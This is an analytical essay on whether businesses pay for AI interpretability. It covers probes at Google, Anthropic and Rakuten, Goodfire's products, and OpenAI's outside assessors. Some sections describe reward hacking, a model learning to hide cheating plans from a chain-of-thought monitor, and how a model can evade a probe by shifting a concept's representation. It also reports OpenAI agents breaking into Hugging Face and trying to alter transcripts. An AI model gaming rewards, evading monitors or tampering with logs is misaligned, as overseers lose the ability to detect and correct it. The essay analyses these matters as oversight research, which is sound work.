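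Goodfire's researchers also had their own reasons for the move to Silico. In early 2026 the company began to promote intentional design, its term for using knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training. Balsam and chief scientist Tom McGrath discuss the plan in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution. With $150m of new funding, Goodfire can follow its research interests for some time without customer demand, so the move doesn't prove that customers wanted it.

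Even strong sales of Silico would be hard to interpret, because the product includes an automated researcher and software for managing clusters of specialised chips. Both would be useful to a team that never looks at a model's features, so a customer might pay $1,000 a month mainly to run more experiments with fewer people.

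## Monitoring and training with signals from inside the model

In AxBench, probes were poor at changing a model's behaviour but very good at detecting a concept. Detection is also the most advanced commercial use of a model's internals. Google and Anthropic run probes on traffic to their own models, Rakuten runs them on messages to its AI agent, and Goodfire has begun to use probe scores in training.

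### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is the constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software raises an alarm. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, introduces linear probes as "the dumbest possible technique". Their simplicity is a large part of their appeal to anyone who has to check every message.

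In the bank's two-activation model, conversations with investment advice average (4, 3) and other conversations average (1, −1). If the bank uses its steering direction, (0.6, 0.8), as w, the average advice conversation scores 4.8 before adding b, and the average of the rest scores −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3, so setting b to −2.3 puts the dividing line at zero. The message from the customer who asked about savings has activations of (3, 2), so it scores 1.1 and sets off a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would let her message through, along with any real advice that scores less than 1.5.

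Researchers choose w and b from labelled examples, and collecting these can be more work than running the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied monitors for models that cheat during training. For its coding probe, the researchers collected five attempts at each of 704 programming problems from each of three models that had already learned to cheat, a total of 10,560 attempts, in addition to those from the original model. An automatic checker could label the attempts, but a bank would not have such a checker for investment advice.

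Once a probe exists, running it costs almost nothing, because the model computes its activations anyway in order to write. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, gives the arithmetic for a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. One multiplication and one addition per activation makes

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

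Running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 54 billion per token. The probe adds less than 0.001% to that. A separate language model reviewing the same text has to do its own full calculation.

Activations take some work to collect, even for a company that runs the model itself. The software that serves large models merges and splits users' requests to keep the chips busy, so engineers have to work out which activations belong to which text. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes modifying one such program to save activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Ten machines with eight chips each could save one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, filling about 33 terabytes. Goodfire needed that much data to train an SAE. A probe needs far less, and once it is running, nobody has to store the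 activations. A bank that rents a model can't modify the serving software, so it has to buy the probe from its supplier or go without one.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten found a way around this problem. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* explains that the company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages before the messages reached outside model providers. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss very little. Rakuten also had to train it on invented messages, because it did not want to use real users' details.

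Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the design, in which each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the main one. An SAE converts the activations of one middle layer into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses these to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them.

The filter therefore uses one model's internals to screen text for another. It doesn't let Rakuten inspect the model that answers its users, which could be closed. A bank that rents its assistant could buy the same kind of filter. It would be a text filter built from activations, and would compete directly with AWS's topic filter.

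This design also weakens the usual cost argument for probes, because Rakuten has to run Llama just to obtain the activations. Latent Space's summary of its interview with Goodfire's staff lists not needing a second large model among the advantages of probes, but Rakuten's probes do need a second model, though a small one. Even so, according to Goodfire, prompted language models that did the job about as well cost between 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1).

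Goodfire measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the proportion of the filter's alarms that are correct and the proportion of the personal data it finds. The probe scored 96%. Llama scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data, so its activations contained a lot of information that prompting did not bring out.

The most important comparison for a buyer is with ordinary fine-tuning, and it is less favorable to the SAE probe. Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same invented data. DeBERTa matched the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it on a looser measure that accepted partial matches. Goodfire acknowledges this and says that some companies should just fine-tune. It argues for probes because a company already running the model the probes read from can add detectors for other things at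 almost no cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That makes sense for a company with dozens of compliance rules, but ordinary fine-tuning would apparently have been enough for four kinds of personal data.

Probes that used the SAE did better than plain probes. That surprised Goodfire, since the Google DeepMind team and others had found the reverse. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including that the invented messages differed greatly from real ones and that much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama handles poorly. In tests on English alone, the SAE's advantage disappeared. Goodfire also argues that readable features help a company check that a probe isn't relying on an accidental pattern in the data, but it doesn't report such a check in its post. Rakuten paid for a cheap and accurate filter, and any benefit from readable features went mostly to the engineers who built it.

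### Probes at Google and Anthropic

Less than a year after DeepMind researchers gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, some of them were helping to put probes into a commercial product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The main difficulty was long messages. A basic probe averages its score over every token. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 3.5 in a message of 20 tokens, but about −0.99 in a message of 10,000, so the probe misses the request. In DeepMind's tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The team's preferred design missed 3%. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless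 text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. Training an existing design on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The team compared methods by combining each one's error rates into a weighted average. False alarms on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions 2. These weights reflect the concerns of a company with millions of customers, because attacks are rare and a safeguard that keeps interrupting ordinary users is a bad product.

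On this measure the preferred probe had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a reviewer, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Kramár and colleagues write in places that their probes outperform the language models. Their main results don't support this, although the error bars are wide. The probe also missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised as part of a story, twice as many as Flash.

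The probe and Flash can be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and Flash reviewing the rest. When Flash reviewed 8% of messages, the combination had a lower error than either alone. A combination could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. A company therefore doesn't have to choose between monitoring a model's internals and monitoring text, because the probe makes Flash affordable. Google has since deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

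Anthropic reached much the same design. Its first classifiers for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing required, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In separate work in 2025, Anthropic estimated that using its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen a larger one added about 25%. An improved classifier that read both sides of a conversation added 50%. The present system uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computing, which adds about 1% overall. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction in added computing compared with the improved classifier, roughly consistent with these figures. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, down 87% from the original classifiers.

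A provider that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $237m for the original safeguards and about $10m for the new ones. That saving makes the new safeguards attractive even if no customer asks for legibility. Customers get fewer wrongful refusals and perhaps lower prices, and most will never know that the provider uses a probe. These are the strongest commercial uses of model internals so far, but neither led to a sale for an interpretability company, because Google and Anthropic built the probes themselves.

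### Monitors for rent and false alarms

Companies that host open-weight models also control the serving software, so they can sell probes to customers who could not install them themselves. In October 2026 Goodfire began offering monitors through Baseten, one such host. In the seller's own tests on Kimi K3, monitoring a million exchanges reportedly cost about $185, compared with $5,420 and $200,000 for two external monitors. In the same tests, the probes reportedly detected 93% of malicious use and raised false alarms on 5.5% of harmless use.

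Because malicious users are rare, a false alarm rate of 5.5% means that most of the monitor's alerts are false. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious. In a million sessions, the monitor flags 930 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 54,945 of the other 999,000. So 98.3% of its alerts are false, or about 59 for every real one.

If a person spent a minute on each alert, the review would take about 930 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $28,000, roughly 150 times what the probe cost. A second automatic check would be cheaper. If each session is one exchange, sending only the flagged sessions to the $200,000 monitor would cost about $11,200, bringing the total to about 6% of the cost of running that monitor on everything. However, the 70 malicious sessions that the probe missed would never reach the second check.

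The same monitor is much more useful where bad behaviour is common:

| Share of sessions that are bad | Real alerts per million | False alerts per million | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 98.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 85.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 93,000 | 49,500 | 34.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 5.6% |

If one session in 1,000 is harmful, false alarms would have to fall to about 0.09% of harmless sessions for half the alerts to be real. DeepMind's preferred probe had a false alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short messages, in a different test of a narrower problem. A host that sells only monitoring leaves its customers to sort the real alerts from many false ones.

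The low cost may attract customers, but it also limits the seller's revenue. At $185 per million exchanges, the partners would have to monitor 54 billion exchanges to bring in $10m. They could charge more, since the cheaper external monitor costs 29 times as much, but a host that can train its own probes has a strong reason to do so. A company like Goodfire can probably charge for labelled data and a reputation for accuracy, which are harder to copy than the probe itself.

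### Detecting models that game their scores

Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. An agent can sometimes collect the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer key, which researchers call reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of agents.

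Goodfire's definition is broad enough to include reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem. These are much milder than breaking into a company's computers, so the 96% figure is not a rate of serious misconduct. Developers would still want to know about them, because a score obtained from memory is a poor guide to what the model can do for a customer.

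The researchers used difference-in-means on simple invented examples of code to find an internal direction for reward hacking. They then looked for the ordinary web text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another was about a map-making AI that cheated by hiding information it would need later. So the direction isn't specific to code, which is encouraging. The title still goes further than the evidence, which shows only that a pattern associated with cheating is active when the models cheat. It doesn't settle whether the models know they are cheating, but a developer who only wants to stop the cheating doesn't need to answer that question.

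Goodfire says that probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and find cases that language models miss when they review the agent's chain of thought. If so, this is one of the few jobs for which text-level tools leave a serious gap. The text can be incomplete or unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Goodfire notes that the models tried to alter their transcripts. An agent that can run commands on the computer where its logs are stored may have plenty of opportunity to do this, while a bank's assistant has little.

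The buyers here are the people who train models. An alarm lets them stop a run while it is going wrong, or find and repair a test that can't be passed honestly. False alarms are less of a problem for them than for a host. If half of all attempts involve cheating, only about 6% of alerts from a probe as accurate as the one on Baseten would be false.

### From monitoring to training

If a probe can detect bad behaviour, a developer can also use its score to train the behaviour away. The attraction is again the lower cost. A mathematical answer is easy to check, but checking whether every statement in a long biography is true requires a person or a larger model to look things up.

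Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro checked Gemma's claims using web search, and the Goodfire team trained probes to predict the results of those checks from Gemma's activations. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

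Grading with probes was about 90 times cheaper than grading with Gemini. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did about as well on standard tests. But most of the improvement came from monitoring. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model:

- the trained model avoided about 10 before any correction;
- placing corrections in the answer as the model wrote it prevented about 35 more;
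- the corrections themselves resolved another 13.

So 48 of the 58 depend on keeping the probes running. The best result also required the system to generate 32 possible corrections each time and use the probes to pick one. When the researchers added the monitor to the original Gemma and put corrections into its answers, hallucinations fell by about 31% without any new training. A customer who wants a more truthful assistant would largely be paying the ongoing cost of a live monitor.

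On 5 November 2026 Goodfire published a more general version. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a penalty to whatever the developer is already training for:

L = R + λω

The model is trained to make L as small as possible. R measures how badly the model does its task, ω measures how far it breaks a rule about its internal concepts, and λ sets how much the rule counts.

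The rules can limit either expression, which is how much of a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, or reliance, which is how much the concept affects a decision. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. It may represent an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't change if only the gender changes. A reviewer can't tell from one application and its score whether gender mattered. The researchers measure how much the score responds when they vary the concept inside the model, and they penalise the square of that response.

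Reliance rules are most useful when the training data alone can't teach a model what to rely on. In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so a model could get all of them right by looking only at the background. Further training on the same pictures won't correct this, but penalising the background concept did. The trained models reached the highest possible accuracy on the hardest group of test pictures. The method did equally well on chest X-rays with a misleading clue, where an SAE helped to identify the concept to penalise. A hospital might well pay for this method, because a model that relies on the wrong part of an X-ray can pass every test at one hospital and fail at the next.

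The language experiments used models closer to what most businesses buy. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, a reliance penalty reduced the sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) they would otherwise have learned from their training data. No single example taught them to flatter, so there were no obvious examples to delete, and changing only the data or the training objective did not work. The models kept their general abilities.

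Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test of whether models would cheat on maths puzzles. The researchers gave the models a file of answers and told them not to open it. The models learned to look almost every time under ordinary training, but almost never did when training used a probe's score as a penalty. The researchers then gave both versions chess problems. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and the other less than 1% of the time.

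The effect is very large, and more interesting because it carried over from maths to chess. But the result is early, and Booth puts the models at about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to use, but so far that is a hope. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who has worked on interpretability for almost a decade, told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough. She added that its use will depend partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns.

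### Learning to satisfy the probe

Many safety researchers regard this kind of training as a bad idea even if it works. A probe is useful to an inspector because nobody has trained the model to influence it. Once the developer rewards a low probe score, the model may learn to produce that score while continuing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. A customer who paid for control would then be less able to inspect the model, and might not have gained the control.

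The bank's model shows how little this requires. Suppose the supplier penalises the advice score, which depends on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The model can bring the score down by giving less advice. It can also start to represent advice along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the old direction. An activation of (4, −3) then scores

4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0

before the constant, well below the average for advice. The later layers can still use the concept, the assistant still recommends funds, and the monitor is quiet. No intention to deceive is necessary. Training simply adjusts the network in whatever way reduces the penalty without hurting the task.

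OpenAI found something similar with text in 2025. When its researchers penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its chain of thought, the model learned to cheat without writing down the plan. When this result came up on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath agreed that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research.

Goodfire replies more fully in the November paper, which treats the objection as something to test. Fel and colleagues describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, as in the bank's case. A new probe trained on fresh examples then detects it. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), the new probe gives the activation (4, −3) a score of 5.

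A concept can also remain in a form that no linear probe can detect well. Suppose that conversations with advice now produce either 3 or −3 along some direction, in equal numbers, while all others produce 0. Both groups average 0, so difference-in-means finds nothing. Squaring the numbers gives 9 for conversations with advice and 0 for the others, so a probe that uses squares would work. Finally, the concept can disappear from the layer, perhaps because the model no longer uses it or because the same information is now elsewhere in the network.

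How often the original probe fails depends on how the developer uses it. The risky method lets training adjust the activations used to compute the score. In the reward hacking experiments, this stopped the cheating but made the original probe much worse at detecting it, although a newly trained linear probe recovered the signal. A safer method treats the score as a fixed grade for a finished answer, so training can make well-graded answers more likely but doesn't directly push the model to change how it represents them. The original probe then stayed mostly reliable. Another option is to take the score from a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did when they graded Gemma's corrections. In tests on harmful answers, a fixed probe on a frozen copy led to less harm for the same usefulness than probes that the researchers kept updating, and it left the trained model easier to monitor.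 A frozen copy still doesn't give full protection, because the model can learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

These results rebut the strongest version of the objection, that training on a probe inevitably makes a model unreadable, but weaker versions remain plausible. Goodfire, which ran the tests, sells tools to developers who might use the technique, and Fel and colleagues accept that other ways of escaping a probe may appear in larger models. Retraining a probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which researchers have when they plan an experiment around it. A developer whose monitor has stopped flagging anything may see no reason to collect such examples, and the behaviour that matters most could be one that nobody has thought to label.

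Making a model's internals harder to read may also cause problems for companies other than the developer. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model against a probe for cheating and publishes the weights. The developer gets the better-behaved model it wanted and can train a new probe if it needs one. A host that applies its existing probe to the new release may see hardly any alerts and conclude that the model is safe. To check, the host would have to collect labelled examples and train a new probe, and a bank that rents the model from the host could do neither. The developer could help them both with very little effort by publishing which concepts it trained against and how, but buyers would have to know to ask for this information.

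## Why model developers say they invest in interpretability

Model developers can read their own models' activations, and several employ researchers to work out what those activations mean. Their stated reasons fall into five groups: safety, scientific interest, better or cheaper models, customer demand, and regulation or public pressure. Only customer demand would directly show that buyers want interpretable models, and developers rarely give it as their main reason.

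### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for interpretability mainly on safety grounds in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power, because they can't rely on a deceptive model's answers to reveal its deception. Similarly, they learn of a jailbreak that gets past their misuse filters only when somebody finds it by trying. Amodei thinks looking inside the model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model holds.

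He hopes for something like a medical scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, and he describes an early trial in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although it doesn't show whether they needed the tools.

Anthropic's history makes the safety motive easier to believe. Amodei writes that the founders made interpretability central to the company from the start, and in 2021 they were already working out its mathematics for language models. Anthropic released Claude about two years later, so customers can't have been the original reason. Amodei's essay also gives a scientific reason. Models can predict features of DNA and proteins from patterns that biologists don't understand, and interpretability might explain those patterns.

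Amodei makes two commercial arguments for interpretability. He first argues that businesses keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. These businesses want control, and would presumably accept any method that set those limits. He also argues that opacity is sometimes a legal barrier, as in mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation. This is closer to a demand for legibility, though it depends on what kind of explanation the law accepts.

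Amodei then announces that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. This is weaker evidence that customers will pay than it seems out of context, because the remark comes in a passage urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Amodei tells competitors who don't want Anthropic to have that advantage to invest more themselves. A company counting on the advantage would normally keep quiet about it. Either Amodei cared more about spreading the research than about beating his rivals, or he didn't expect the advantage to be large. He may also have wanted potential customers, such as banks, to read the remark.

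That same month Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50m funding round. The press release in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) gives two different explanations for investing. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, an investor that needs Goodfire to find customers, said Goodfire would help enterprises understand, guide and control their AI systems. Amodei addressed a problem Anthropic has as a developer, and didn't mention enterprises. He called mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable, and presented this as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

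IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was its first direct investment in another startup. The reported amount was only $1m, which is little evidence of what the technology is worth.

In the essay, Amodei opposes requiring developers to scan their models, because the methods are too immature for anyone to know what a law should require. He would prefer a rule requiring developers to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would look good under such a rule because it already does much of this work. Amodei also argues that restricting chip exports to China would give interpretability more time to mature. That may be true, but a company with Chinese competitors would have reason to favour the restrictions anyway.

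### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI says it wants to better understand how models work, citing AI's growing effect on decisions in fields such as science and education. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, which makes its function hard to work out. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained models with far fewer connections, hoping that people could trace each step.

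A forum version of the announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that fully understanding OpenAI's most powerful models is a long way off. It presents the method as a complement to analysing ordinary models after training. A company preparing to sell readable models would probably describe them with more confidence, so it is reasonable to believe OpenAI when it says this is research.

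The business case came from the trade press. VentureBeat wrote that sparse models could help enterprises understand how models make decisions, and that this could make organisations more willing to trust AI. That may be right, but the article is evidence of what a technology journalist thinks businesses want. Anyone who judges demand from such coverage could easily mistake a research project for a response to customers.

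Curiosity also seems to have played a part in OpenAI's interest in Goodfire. When Goodfire's Nick Cammarata published his research on neurons in October 2026, some OpenAI staff were ecstatic. The AI blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who thought it might mark "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Evžen Wybitul wrote that half his feed was enthusiastic OpenAI people from outside the field, and the other half was interpretability researchers who said the work was fine. If Altman, who is reportedly interested in the research, is as enthusiastic as these staff, OpenAI may pay for interpretability well before any customer asks for it.

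Google DeepMind's researchers have been more pragmatic. When they turned from sparse autoencoders to probes, they judged each method by how well it did a job Google needed done. Cost also mattered, since Gemini's probes are far cheaper than a language model acting as reviewer.

Anthropic's probes likewise made its safeguards much cheaper to run. Savings are the most believable of the five reasons, because any company would want them, whatever it thinks about AI risk. But they give developers little reason to make the whole model interpretable. A probe for cyberattacks only has to detect one kind of request, and it can work without anyone understanding the rest of the network.

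### How much a stated reason is worth

A statement is informative only if the developer would have been less likely to make it had the reason been false. In probability terms, its weight is

P(statement | the reason is real) / P(statement | the reason is not real)

Suppose that 95% of developers who care deeply about safety would say interpretability makes AI safer, and that 80% of those who don't would say so too because it sounds good. Developers who care are then only about 1.2 times as likely to say it, so hearing it should raise a 50% estimate that a developer cares to only about 54%. Now suppose 60% of the developers who care would monitor all their training runs with probes, compared with 10% of the others. That ratio is 6, so seeing a developer do this would raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an action that takes money or effort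 can be stronger evidence than many essays.

How far to trust a developer's statements about interpretability depends on the audience. A company raising money benefits if investors believe in a large future market. The revenue figures it gives them still deserve some trust, because investors can inspect the accounts before they pay and may sue over false figures. A plan deserves much less trust because it can be vague. For instance, Anthropic's reported plan to spend part of its March 2025 funding on interpretability could mean half of the money or one-hundredth of it.

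Customers are better off when they can test a seller's claims or write them into a contract. A provider that promises fewer wrongful refusals will soon lose credibility if its assistant keeps refusing ordinary questions, but a promise that a model is "interpretable" is much harder to check.

Developers speaking to regulators want to show that their voluntary measures are good enough, because the alternative may be a law they dislike. They also face penalties for false statements, so their specific factual claims are more reliable than their general assurances. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help check safety claims, find blind spots and foster trust. Checking claims and finding blind spots requires assessors who can find real faults, but a company could try to build trust with a much gentler assessment.

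Amodei was writing for several of these audiences and also for recruits, since his essay mentions open jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. A researcher with several offers may well choose the company with the more inspiring purpose. His statement that lenders can't use some AI models is probably more reliable than his talk of an advantage, because sellers don't usually admit that a profitable market can't use their product. But the statement also supports his call for more interpretability research, so it wasn't entirely against his interest.

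### Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a programme of embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work with its internal models and systems for a limited period. Goodfire's participation is the best-documented case of a leading developer bringing in a commercial interpretability company. It followed a summer of safety failures.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described unwanted actions by a model that staff were using for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had missed them, and it suspended access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. None of these changes requires reading the model's activations. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same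 month, and the company was trying to explain the summer's breaches during the acquisition talks with Goodfire reported by The Information.

ITPro reports that OpenAI explained the assessments by citing the public's need for a clearer view of how AI companies manage risks, and its own commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. OpenAI's announcement didn't present customer demand as a reason. In September Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, so he was also under pressure to keep that promise.

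California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably did not prompt the programme, because Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until about the start of October, says he saw outside auditors already negotiating over access in the week he left. The September promise and the summer's incidents fit the timing better.

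The four assessors have different jobs, and thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test specific claims, such as whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions. It will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

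Goodfire will use its own software to analyse models' internals during training, so that OpenAI can monitor the runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire calls this work model forensics, according to IT之家, and hopes to find problems that ordinary monitoring would miss. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

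### Critics of the programme

Critics doubt both the assessors' access and their independence. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees can tell assessors what they have failed to look for, so these restrictions seriously limit the assessors' ability to find unexpected problems.

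OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo's terms also offer some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

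Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him, Balesni and a third safety researcher. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, and they dispute its account. Korbak has a grievance, but he also has firsthand experience of how OpenAI deals with outside investigators.

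Mother Jones finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. thezvi welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

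Goodfire is a poor choice as the public's inspector of OpenAI because there are few AI developers and it hopes to sell its technology to several of them, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But its pilot with OpenAI is better evidence of demand than a public audit would be. OpenAI might allow an audit mainly to reassure politicians and hardly care what the auditors learned, whereas findings meant for the researchers who debug its models are worth having only if they help those researchers. The pilot would be stronger evidence if OpenAI renewed it after the political pressure had eased, or disclosed what it was willing to pay.

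### What reaches customers

Developers' actions support the safety and cost reasons better than the commercial one. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which probes first read a model's activations, reviewing models then check its reasoning and tool use, and other AI agents investigate the full transcript. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

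When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents broke in. OpenAI knew what kind of incident it was looking for, and the result doesn't show how much the probes added to the text-level checks. Even so, an earlier alarm is clearly useful to a company that has been through such an incident, whether or not its customers hear about it.

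| Use of a model's internals | Main user | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on traffic to Gemini | Google | A cheaper safeguard |
| Probes on traffic to Claude | Anthropic | A safeguard that wrongly refuses fewer requests |
| Probes on OpenAI's training runs and staff use of Codex | OpenAI | No direct access |
| Goodfire's analysis of OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI's researchers | Some published findings |
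| Golden Gate Claude | The public, for a short time in 2024 | A demonstration |

Customers cannot inspect the activations behind an answer in any of these cases. No leading developer appears to sell that access to its best models. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some weaker models, so customers can inspect those models' activations for free.

Low demand may not be the only reason developers withhold activations, which might help a rival copy a model or help an attacker learn to get past its probes. But a developer could keep the activations private and sell readings of them, such as a note on each of the bank assistant's answers recording whether a probe for investment advice had fired. If many banks were offering to pay for such notes, one of the three companies would probably have tried to sell them by now. The developer would still risk giving wrong readings, which a customer's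 lawyer could one day produce in court.

By November 2026, 19 months after Amodei laid out a commercial plan for interpretability in an essay, Anthropic had put probes into Claude's safeguards but did not appear to offer lenders, or anyone else, explanations of Claude's decisions based on its internals. The science may not be ready. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% of the model's concepts at most. He set no date for a product, but his goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

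A recent change at OpenAI may be better evidence about architecture than any of these statements. About a year after OpenAI published its work on sparse models, Understanding AI reported that the company had changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of their chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may also make them harder to oversee because they write down less of their reasoning. The three dismissed researchers had been raising this concern.

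Nobody outside OpenAI has shown how much the change reduces readability, if at all. But if the report is right, OpenAI risked making its models harder to read in exchange for capability, at a time when it had unusually strong reasons to understand them. The change could also increase its need for work like Goodfire's. If a model writes down less, OpenAI can learn less from transcripts and may have to rely more on tools that read activations.

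## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons

In his essay on interpretability, Amodei cited mortgage assessment as a case where the law can keep opaque AI out of a market. US lenders have had to explain their refusals for decades, so their choices show what buyers do when the law requires explanations. This requirement seems to have slowed the spread of opaque scoring models, but lenders can also meet it with software that explains a model after training, which several companies now sell.

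### The duty and what changed in 2025 and 2026

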